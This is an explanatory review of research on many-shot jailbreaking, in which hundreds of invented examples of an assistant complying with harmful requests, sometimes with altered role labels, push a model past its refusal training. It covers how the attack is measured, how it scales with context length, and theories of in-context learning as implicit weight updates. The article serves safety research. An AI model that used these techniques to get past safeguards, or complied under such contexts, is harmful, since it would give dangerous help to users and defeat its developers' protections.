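# Can theories of in-context learning predict when long contexts override a model's safety training?

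## What does it mean for a long context to override safety training?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given an input, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, a sampling procedure picks one, and repeating this builds an answer. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. In 2024, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, described one of the simplest ways this training can fail. They placed hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before a request that the model would normally refuse, and the model answered it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, had not changed.

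In-context learning is when a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Several mathematical theories describe it. A correct theory should hold for harmful examples as well as harmless ones, so it should help predict when a long context will override safety training.

### What the model reads

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, counting instructions, documents and the conversation so far. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of 1 million tokens. That is roughly 2,500 pages, since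 Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A window that size easily holds hundreds of worked examples, which would not have fit into most models of early 2023.

Chat models usually rely on special tokens to mark each stretch of text as coming from the system (the developer's instructions), the user or the assistant, as Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) describe in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. During training, text marked as the assistant's nearly always shows the behaviour the developer wants. But the network receives everything as one sequence, and the marks are just more tokens in it.

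Nearly all of these models are transformers, stacks of identical-looking blocks with different weights. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every block updates that vector in two steps. Leaving out some engineering detail, the steps for the token at position i are:

- Attention: hᵢ becomes hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ, where the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions, V is a matrix fixed by training, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1.
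- Feed-forward network: hᵢ becomes hᵢ + F(hᵢ), where F is the same function at every position.

The block computes new attention weights for each input, based on how well the vector at position i matches the vector at position j. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, since the feed-forward network works on one token's vector at a time. So if three hundred earlier examples change the answer to a final request, attention must have carried information from them, though the feed-forward networks may then transform it. After the last block, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

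### Learning a rule from a few sentences

Suppose an input contains several film reviews with reversed labels, so that every enthusiastic review is marked "negative" and every hostile one "positive". The input ends with a new, unlabelled enthusiastic review. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words will label it "positive", while one that has picked up the reversed rule will label it "negative".

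Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on several classification tasks, with 16 examples for each label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that had adopted the reversed rule would score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct examples to 22.5% with reversed ones, while small models barely fell below chance. Google's PaLM dropped as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions never fell meaningfully below chance. The extra training had made it harder for examples to override the labels' ordinary meanings. This is a harmless version of the conflict between examples in a prompt and a model's training to refuse.

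Reversal is often incomplete. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, eight reversed examples of film-review sentiment. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 47.4%, which is close to chance and does not show that the model consistently followed the reversed labels. Wei and colleagues used four times as many examples on two-label tasks, so model size may not be the whole explanation. The task also matters. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion weights, some without standard attention, learned reversed labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text supplied.

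The effect can also appear suddenly. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave six small models eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models classified the dog correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was still 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but zero when all eight were. Liu argues that the models retrieve an answer from the labels in the prompt rather than inferring a rule. If so, some apparent in-context learning is closer to copying, which a theory based on learning will have trouble explaining.

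Putting examples in the input does not always have the same effect as training on them. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that in-context learning alone struggled severely on one reasoning task with reversed labels, while fine-tuning, which further trains the weights on the same kind of examples, did much better. The leading theory of in-context learning, which treats reading a context as a kind of temporary weight update, has to allow for this difference.

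### Where refusals come from

A model fresh from its first round of training on large amounts of text has no dependable habit of refusing. Developers add one afterwards. In supervised training, they collect harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, then adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to be minimised as a weighted sum:

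w × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − w) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

The loss is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and w sets how much the refusals count. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusals need to make up only about 5% of the training data for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

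Reinforcement training works on answers the model writes itself. A fixed rule or a second model trained on human preferences scores the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the weights shift towards high-scoring answers. A related method, preference optimisation, skips the scoring and trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The choice of method makes a large difference. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised training with preference optimisation, starting from the same untuned Llama-3.1-8B and testing on a standard set of harmful requests, some direct and some disguised. The share of harmful answers fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with supervised training and to 1.2% with preference optimisation.

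Both versions also refused more harmless requests that were written to look alarming, with refusal rates rising from 6.0% to 59.6% and 34.4% respectively. Xue and colleagues attribute this side effect to the wording of the requests. They took harmful training requests, removed the harmful part and kept the rest, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A model trained only on refusals rejected all of these harmless rewrites. With harmless examples mixed in at w = 0.2, it still rejected 71%, compared with under 4% before training. The model had learned a statistical association between features of a request and refusal, which is stored in the same weights it uses for everything else.

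The problem is hard to fix because a model needs attention to carry information from examples to the final request. Without it, the model could not follow a user's sample translations or house style. The same mechanism also carries information from examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Anil and colleagues found that the effects of harmful and harmless examples both follow power laws. They infer that if the same circuits produce both effects, protecting refusals without damaging in-context learning "may prove challenging". However, different mechanisms can produce similar curves, so this finding does not establish that the circuits are the same. Commercial systems also do not rely on refusal training alone. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes separate safeguards that flag many cybersecurity and biology queries and send them to less capable models.

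### The many-shot jailbreak and how to measure it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training is meant to prevent. A many-shot jailbreak is a single input that begins with a long series of invented exchanges, called "shots", in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. It ends with the request the attacker wants answered.

The attack did not work at all on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model, with five shots, but it worked consistently on several kinds of request with 256. Anil and colleagues tested inputs of up to nearly 70,000 tokens on their set of malicious requests and saw no levelling off in the attack's effectiveness. Saying that the context has overridden safety training means comparing two runs with the same model weights and final request but different preceding text. This comparison alone does not show that the content of the examples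 caused the change, because Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that long stretches of harmless or meaningless filler can also weaken refusals.

The obvious measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of test requests that draw a harmful answer. Another model usually judges which answers are harmful. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models under eleven types of attack. They found that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% of the total, and that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

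Judge errors distort low rates most. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) analyses this problem in terms of how often a judge catches real successes and how often it raises false alarms. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a hundredfold increase in the true rate, from 0.01% to 1%, raises the reported rate only from 5.0% to 5.9%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) stresses that counting rules matter too. With a true rate of 1% per attempt, a study that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report nearly 10%.

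The second measure avoids judges and sampling. Researchers fix a particular harmful answer in advance and read off the probability the model gives it after n shots. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

NLL = −log P(answer | n examples, final request)

They average this over many requests and many choices of examples. Lower values mean the harmful answer has become more likely. The arithmetic shows what this buys:

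| Probability of the harmful answer | NLL | Expected number in 100 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50 |

The NLL halves between the first row and the third, but almost every sampled answer is still a refusal. At a probability of 0.01, a tester who draws 100 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful one. Judged by its success rate, the attack therefore looks like a failure that abruptly starts to work, even though the NLL falls steadily throughout. A theory can extrapolate that steady decline.

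NLL measures the probability of only one exact wording, so it can be high even when the model would readily comply in other words. It also grows with length: a 200-token answer has an NLL of 139 if each token has a probability of one half. Ackerman and Panickssery accordingly call NLL a proxy and plot the average per token. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide, so Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models. Because NLL covers only one wording, using it to forecast harmful answers takes a further step, from the probability of that text to the probability that the model complies at all.

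### Looking inside

Both measures use only the model's output. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its activations, the vectors inside the model, one per token at each layer. A direction is a line through the space of activations along which some property varies. Nguyen and colleagues obtain one for refusal by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The one in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a model's internal state to estimate the probability that the model will refuse. Steering replaces an activation h with h + c·v, where v is the direction and c sets the strength, so that a positive c pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about a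 property, while steering tests whether changing that information changes the model's behaviour.

A model can compute one answer and write another. In Liu's cat-and-dog experiment, the right answer could be read from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B almost every time, but later layers overrode it. Something similar may happen to refusals. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put increasing numbers of harmful examples before a fixed harmful request. The request's activation moved from the region typical of harmful prompts towards the one typical of harmless prompts. They interpret this shift as a sign that the examples act like a temporary round of harmful training that doesn't change the weights. If they are right, can the theory be used to predict which trained behaviours will fail, and at what context length? And can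 an observer with access to the activations detect the shift as it happens, even in a model that does nothing to resist it?

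## How does the effect grow with the number of examples?

In their 2024 experiments, Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all of which newer models have long since replaced. Their fullest figures are for Claude 2.0, and they fill in the rise between the failure at 5 examples and the consistent success at 256. They sorted their harmful requests into four categories, and the lowest and highest success rates among the four were:

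| Examples in the context | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 64.5% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% |

Most of the rise comes after 16 examples. Every listed rate is a multiple of 1/256, so each was probably calculated from 256 answers. If so, the highest rate at eight examples represents three harmful answers. The judging model's labels matched human labels about 98% of the time, so even those three could be errors.

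Other behaviours took fewer examples to elicit. After about eight examples of an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time. All five models almost always gave the undesirable answer to yes/no questions about psychopathic traits once the context held more than about 128 examples.

The NLL of the harmful answers was already falling while the success rate stayed near zero. Measuring it at many context lengths also takes little compute. A model predicts each answer only from the text before it, so one pass over a context of 100 question-and-answer pairs gives an NLL for each of the 100 answers. Anil and colleagues averaged the NLL at each position over many contexts and looked for a formula that fitted the averages.

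### The power law

The formula they chose is a power law with a constant added:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and K is a floor that the NLL approaches as n grows but never reaches. C is the gap between the NLL and K after one example. The exponent α sets how quickly that gap shrinks, since each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(−α).

If K is zero, then log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on log-log axes with intercept log C and slope −α. If K is positive, the line bends and levels off as n grows. The intercept is the value of log NLL at n = 1. Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no examples, which is only loosely true because the formula gives an infinite NLL at n = 0.

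Suppose K = 0 and α = 0.5, and compare a model with C = 4 to one with C = 8:

| Examples | NLL if C = 4 | Probability of the answer | NLL if C = 8 | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.5 | 61% |

When α is 0.5, reaching an NLL of 1 takes 16 examples if C is 4 and 64 if C is 8. Reaching any target NLL takes (C / target)^(1/α) examples, so doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). That factor is 4 when α is 0.5, 16 when α is 0.25 and 1,024 when α is 0.1. Safety training in these experiments mostly raised C, which delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

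The evidence for this formula is much stronger for some tasks than others. On the yes/no questions, Anil and colleagues plot NLLs from about 10 down to 0.001, and a line is unlikely to stay straight over four powers of ten by chance. On the long harmful answers, the NLLs stay between roughly 400 and 560 as the number of examples goes from 1 to 64. Many gently falling curves would look straight over such a narrow range. The researchers gave no error bars, arguing that a trend repeated across several datasets was worth more than a precise result on one.

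The lines also become straight only after enough examples. To cover the early part, they tried a "bounded" power law:

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The extra constant n_c marks roughly where the power law begins. Below it, the curve is nearly flat, and at n = 0 it has the finite value C + K. This version fitted the psychopathy questions well even at small n, though they concede that this may simply be because it has one more adjustable parameter.

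Anil and colleagues found the same form on harmless tasks. They gave the base model of Claude 2.0, before its safety training, increasing numbers of examples from six question-answering datasets covering logic, trivia and common sense, and the NLL of the correct answers fell as a power law. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) also fits a power law to the errors of video models and finds, in one condition, a drop of 5.9% each time the number of examples doubles. Its significance test checks only whether the slope differs from zero, which doesn't establish that the curve is a power law.

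### Replications

A separate group within the same research team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of 200 requests. The best attack HarmBench's makers had tried on that model reached 2%.

In *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) tested six small open models with 418 unsafe question-and-answer pairs in Italian. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 68% with one example to 84% with 32. These models had little resistance to begin with, so the rise is much smaller than Claude 2.0's. The NLL fell as examples accumulated, and each further example made less difference. This pattern is consistent with a power law, but also with many other curves, and Pernisi and colleagues did not fit one. Their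 confidence intervals were also wide.

One of the six models, Google's Gemma 2B, gave fewer unsafe answers with 32 examples than with smaller numbers. Pernisi and colleagues checked its answers by hand and found that it had started producing nonsense, which the judge counted as safe. Its NLL also rose slightly at 32 examples. A falling success rate can therefore mean that the model is producing nonsense rather than refusing.

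Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the result more closely and again found a power law, this time in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. They used Llama 3.1 8B and up to 48 examples, far fewer than current context windows can hold.

Evidence on newer models is harder to compare. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text, using between 0 and 12 examples. In text-only attacks, success rose from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5. These increases took far fewer examples than the increase on Claude 2.0. However, Zhang and colleagues also altered the examples to make them more effective, and success rose with the strength of the alteration. Their results show that the number of examples still matters on recent models, but not how many unaltered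 examples an attack would need.

### Model size and formatting

In the 2024 experiments, Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each model size in the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from harmful examples. Anil and colleagues concluded that larger models might be more susceptible to the attack.

Results in the paper's appendix, however, suggest that whether model size changes the exponent depends on the task. On two standard datasets, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), a single exponent fit all sizes of an older model family, up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models started from a lower NLL and had a lower floor on those tasks, but examples took effect at the same speed. A shared exponent did not fit the psychopathy questions.

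A larger exponent also doesn't necessarily mean a higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. In text-only attacks, the success rate on the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 37% with no examples to 72% with 12. On the largest, with 30 billion, it rose from 21% to 60%. The larger model was safer at every length they tested, although the success rate on it rose slightly more, by 39 percentage points compared with 35. The smaller model is therefore more susceptible if that means a higher starting success rate, but the larger one is if it means a faster rise.

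The kind of context also matters. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measures how strongly a passage in the context influences a model's predictions, using Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Meaningful passages, including false statements, had less influence on larger models, while random material had more. The study does not vary the number of examples, but its results are a reason not to assume that larger models always follow their context more closely.

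Formatting had a simpler effect in the original study, where changing it moved the intercept but left the slope almost the same. Anil and colleagues tested this on the dataset of insults by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating the text into another language, or replacing the labels with "Question" and "Answer". If anything, the unusual formats made the attack more effective, perhaps because the safety training had not covered them.

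Measurements of a model's activations offer a possible explanation. When the researchers replaced the labels in ordinary conversations with arbitrary words, the activations at those words came to resemble those at the real labels within a few exchanges. If a model learns the format this quickly, replacing the labels would mostly affect the start of the curve.

Ackerman and Panickssery's results match this on only one of their four datasets. When they replaced Llama's special role tokens with made-up labels, the slope became significantly flatter on three sets of harmful questions but stayed at −0.013 on the fourth dataset, the insults. They had built the insults dataset from the one Anil and colleagues used, so the two studies agree about the slope where they overlap. But the 2024 result does not support the general claim that formatting never affects the speed of learning. The studies also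 differ on whether unusual labels help the attacker, since the made-up labels made harmful answers less likely on Llama.

### What could produce such a curve?

A transformer block runs several attention operations, known as heads, in parallel. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and copies forward whatever followed them. Anil and colleagues used this idea to build a toy model in which a single head collects information from all the examples and passes it to the final question. The rest of the network gets information about the examples only through this head.

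Let vᵢ be the vector that example i contributes. The head attends equally to all n examples, so its output is close to the average of the vᵢ. A little attention also goes to the token that marks the start of the input. Anil and colleagues considered two situations:

- **Exact repetition.** Every example contributes the same vector v. The start token's share of attention is c/(n + c), where c is a constant, and this share shrinks as examples accumulate. The head's output approaches v with an error proportional to 1/n.
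- **Varied examples.** Each example contributes the general task plus something of its own. In a list of objects and their colours, for instance, "blood: red" carries both "name the colour" and "say red". The individual parts tend to cancel, and by the central limit theorem the average of n independent contributions typically misses its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

The rest of the network turns the head's output into a probability for the harmful answer. When the error is small, this probability changes roughly in proportion to it. The first version of the paper, from April 2024, therefore gave an exponent of 1 for exact repetition and 1/2 for varied examples.

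The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year corrects the exponent for varied examples. Anil and colleagues point out that the errors average to zero over many random choices of examples, so their direct effect on the average probability disappears. The remaining effect depends on the squared error, which is proportional to 1/n, so the exponent is 1 in both situations. The NLL has the same exponent as long as the probability approaches a value above zero.

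This toy model shows how a simple attention mechanism could lead to a power law, but it matches the measurements poorly. Its exponent is always 1, whereas the measured exponent varied with model size. For long harmful answers, the values stay between about 400 and 560 over 1 to 64 examples, so the exponent can be at most about 0.08 if K is zero. If K is large, the exponent could be 1, but then about 94% of the possible fall after the first example would happen by the sixteenth. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to later work.

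Averaging offers another route to a power law, with no particular mechanism behind it. Suppose that on each individual request the NLL above its floor decays exponentially, in proportion to e^(−λn), and that the rate λ differs from request to request. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with shape α and mean α/n_c, the average over all requests is:

∫ e^(−λn) p(λ) dλ = (1 + n/n_c)^(−α)

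This is exactly the bounded power law that fitted the psychopathy questions. For large n it becomes an ordinary power law with exponent α, even though no single request follows one. This happens because requests with high rates soon contribute almost nothing to the average, so it depends increasingly on those with low rates. With three requests whose rates are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the average falls from 0.75 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 10 and 0.12 at n = 100.

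In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of averaging in a related setting, where an attacker makes many separate attempts at the same request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which decays exponentially in k. Yet when they averaged success rates over 159 harmful requests, minus the logarithm of the average fell as a power law in k for most models. They proved that this happens only when enough requests have a p very close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

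The parallel is limited because separate attempts are independent, which guarantees exponential decay on each request, while examples in one context all feed into a single answer. For many-shot jailbreaks, the exponential decay is therefore only an assumption. Plotting the NLL separately for each request would test it. If the individual curves were exponential, the exponent α would depend on the mix of requests in the test set as much as on the model's speed of learning, so a different test set could give a different α for the same model.

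### Can short contexts predict long ones?

Anil and colleagues present their power laws as a way to forecast how long a context an attack needs. This is also what a developer would want from them, since testing at 50 examples is much cheaper than testing at 5,000. But a good fit at short lengths can leave the long-run behaviour open. Take these two curves:

- NLL = 4 n^(−0.25)
- NLL = 3.5 n^(−0.323) + 0.5

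The curves for K = 0 and K = 0.5 differ by less than 4% at every length from 1 to 64 examples, so measurement noise of a few percent would hide the difference. In longer contexts, their predictions diverge. With K = 0, the NLL goes to zero and the harmful answer eventually becomes almost certain, whereas with K = 0.5 the probability of that answer never exceeds 61%.

If the power law comes from averaging, it can also break down. In the example with three requests, the average falls from 0.12 at n = 100 to about 0.00002 at n = 1,000, because only the slowest-decaying request still contributes and it decays exponentially. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, observed such a breakdown when 400 harmful requests were each attempted repeatedly. The exponent drifted upwards with more attempts, until the hardest request determined the curve. Predictions from power laws fitted to the first 100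 attempts were off by factors of roughly 1.4 to 20 for the share of requests still unanswered at up to 10,000 attempts, depending on the model and the judge. Biroli did not vary the number of examples in a context, so those error sizes do not carry over to many-shot jailbreaks.

The only explicit projection for many-shot jailbreaks has not been tested. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to resist the attack and estimated the per-token NLL at which harmful answers begin to appear. They extended the fitted line to that level and projected that the trained model would start to fail at about 256 examples. That would take around 32,000 tokens, four times the window they worked with. Because the line is so shallow, small errors in the fit greatly change where it crosses that level. With the reported intercept, the confidence interval for the slope allows a crossing anywhere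 between about 200 and 2,200 examples. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors in the intercept and the slope would partly offset each other. Still, only a test at those lengths could show whether the line stays straight.

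## In what sense is reading a context like updating the weights?

A curve fitted to short contexts may not hold for long ones. A theory of how a model uses the examples in its context could help to decide which curves to trust. The leading candidate starts by comparing reading examples with fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can then answer a new question with no examples in its input. If the original model gives the same answer after reading those examples, reading them has had the same effect as a weight change, even though the weights stayed fixed. That hypothetical change is called an implicit weight update.

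Two results support the idea that reading a context is like updating the weights. In 2022, several groups showed that a simplified attention layer with suitable weights computes exactly what one step of training on the examples in its context would. In 2025, a group at Google showed that any context has the same effect on an ordinary transformer block as some change to its weights. The 2025 result covers far more models, but the weight change it describes need not resemble one that training would produce.

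### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the move.

Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w·x for an input x. Its loss on N examples is half the average squared error:

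L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent changes the weight by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Suppose w starts at 0, η is 0.2, and the examples (x, y) are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which both follow the rule y = 2x. Then one step gives Δw = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. The loss falls from 5 to 1.25, and the prediction for a new input, x = 3, rises from 0 to 3, which is half of the 6 that the rule gives.

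An attention layer can compute the same number without changing any of the model's weights. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of that token's key vector and the current token's query vector. It then adds up the tokens' value vectors, multiplying each by an attention weight based on its score. Standard attention uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, while linear attention uses the raw scores as weights.

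Let each example be one token that holds both x and y, and let the new input be the token (3, 0). Choose the layer's weights so that x serves as both key and query, −y serves as the value, and the layer multiplies its total by η/N = 0.1:

| Example | Match with the new input | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The total is −30, which becomes −3 after multiplying by 0.1. The layer adds this to the empty y slot of the new token, and a final sign flip gives a prediction of 3, as before. Both methods give the same prediction because both compute 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) × 3. Training sums over the examples and then multiplies by the new input, whereas attention multiplies first and then sums.

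*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives this construction for inputs and outputs of any dimension. The layer also updates the example tokens. Their y values drop from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain after the training step. A second copy of the layer therefore takes a second step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. Each layer corresponds to one step of training, so a longer context changes what each step computes but doesn't add steps.

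The number of examples also matters because the factor 0.1 is a fixed weight that suits two examples. If the context contains each example twice, the same layer outputs 6, which happens to be right. With four copies of each, it outputs 12, which is as far from the right answer as the 0 it would output with an empty context. Softmax attention avoids this particular problem because its scores always sum to 1, so repeating every example equally often doesn't change the result.

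### Does training find this solution?

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks with linear attention on random regression problems, usually with ten examples each. In single-layer networks, the trained weights matched the constructed ones apart from a difference in scale. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on inputs larger than any it was trained on. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and their behavior fit well with a variant of it that also transforms the inputs between steps. The match was worse with softmax attention.

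*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for a single layer of linear attention trained on linear-regression data, weights that carry out one step of gradient descent achieve the lowest possible training loss.

Larger networks can do better than a single gradient step. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can take a gradient step on a linear-regression example. They also proved that a transformer can instead update an exact solution one example at a time. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless problems with eight-dimensional inputs. Its predictions closely matched ordinary least squares, which solves for the best weights directly, and were much further from those of a single gradient step. In the example above,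 least squares would immediately give w = 2 and a prediction of 6. So even on linear regression, whether in-context learning looks like a gradient step depends on the network.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models by rewriting the attention formula. Let W₀q be the output of linear attention when the input contains only the question, where q is the query vector. If the context adds tokens with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the output becomes

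W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀq) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Each vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix, so the context has the same effect as adding the sum of these matrices to W₀. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form, with the prediction errors in place of vᵢ and the inputs in place of kᵢ. Dai and colleagues therefore describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and they tested this analogy on GPT models.

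But the values in the worked example were prediction errors only because the construction made them so. In a language model, the values are whatever training produced, and the algebra doesn't require them to be errors on the demonstrated task. Dai and colleagues also dropped the softmax to get this formula, so it doesn't hold exactly when the softmax is included.

### An identity for any context

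*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs no assumption about the attention layer. It puts the weight change in the feed-forward network, which follows attention in each block.

Let A(x) be the vector that attention passes to the feed-forward network when the model reads only the question x. Let A(C, x) be the corresponding vector when a context C comes first, and let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. The derivation then takes five lines:

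1. Define the context vector as the difference the context makes: δA = A(C, x) − A(x).
2. Look for a matrix M that makes up for removing the context: (W + M) A(x) = W A(C, x).
3. Subtract W A(x) from both sides: M A(x) = W δA.
4. Many matrices satisfy this equation, so choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. The equation fixes the dot product of each row of M with A(x). The shortest vector with a given dot product points along A(x), so every row must be a multiple of A(x)ᵀ.
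5. Work out the multiples and stack the rows: M = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Everything after W now receives the same numbers as it would with the context, so the output is the same. This requires only that A(x) is not zero. M has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. That vector is A(x), so M has no effect on inputs at right angles to it.

A small example confirms the formula. Let

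- W = [[1, 2], [3, 0]], written row by row
- A(x) = (1, 1)
- A(C, x) = (3, 1)

The context vector δA is (2, 0), so W δA = (2, 6). Since ‖A(x)‖² = 2, the formula gives M = [[1, 1], [3, 3]]. Adding this to W gives [[2, 3], [6, 3]], which maps (1, 1) to (5, 9). The original W also maps (3, 1) to (5, 9).

Other matrices would also have worked. One is [[2, 0], [6, 0]], but its squared entries sum to 40 rather than 20.

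### Extending it to modern transformers

The derivation so far leaves out the skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the block's final output. The context also affects the output by this route, which M does not capture. Dherin and colleagues correct for this by also adding δA to the bias, a constant vector added at the end of the block. This second change has the same form as steering, since it adds a vector to the model's activations. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context matched those with the changed parameters to about one part in a million.

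Many recent models lack this bias and have other parts that the original proof did not cover. Google's open Gemma models, for example, use gated feed-forward networks, which multiply the input by two matrices and combine the results entry by entry. They also normalise vectors, or rescale them to a standard size, before and after the feed-forward network. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the identity to these blocks. Each of the two matrices gets its own rank-one change, with the normalised vectors in place of A(x) and A(C, x). A trained vector m, which scales each entry of the feed-forward network's output, takes the place of the missing bias.

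To make up for a shift of 0.5 in an entry, m has to rise by 0.25 if the unscaled output there is 2, but by 500 if it is 0.001. The formula is therefore mathematically exact but prone to error in low-precision arithmetic, and it fails if any entry of the unscaled output is zero. In tests on Gemma 3, the model with changed weights and no context chose the same tokens as the original in 32-bit arithmetic. In a less precise 16-bit format, it matched 87.5% of them, and a more stable version of the formula raised that to 100%.

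The formula extends to many layers from the bottom up. Once the first block's changed weights reproduce its original output, the second block receives the same input as in the original run. The formula then applies to the second block, and so on to the top.

Goldwaser and colleagues reduce this to two conditions. Some change to the parameters must be able to cancel any change in the feed-forward network's input, and another must be able to add any required vector to its output. Llama, Mistral and Falcon meet both conditions, as do mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. A block that ends in normalisation with a fixed scale would not, because its output has a maximum length and the shift produced by attention can exceed any limit. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

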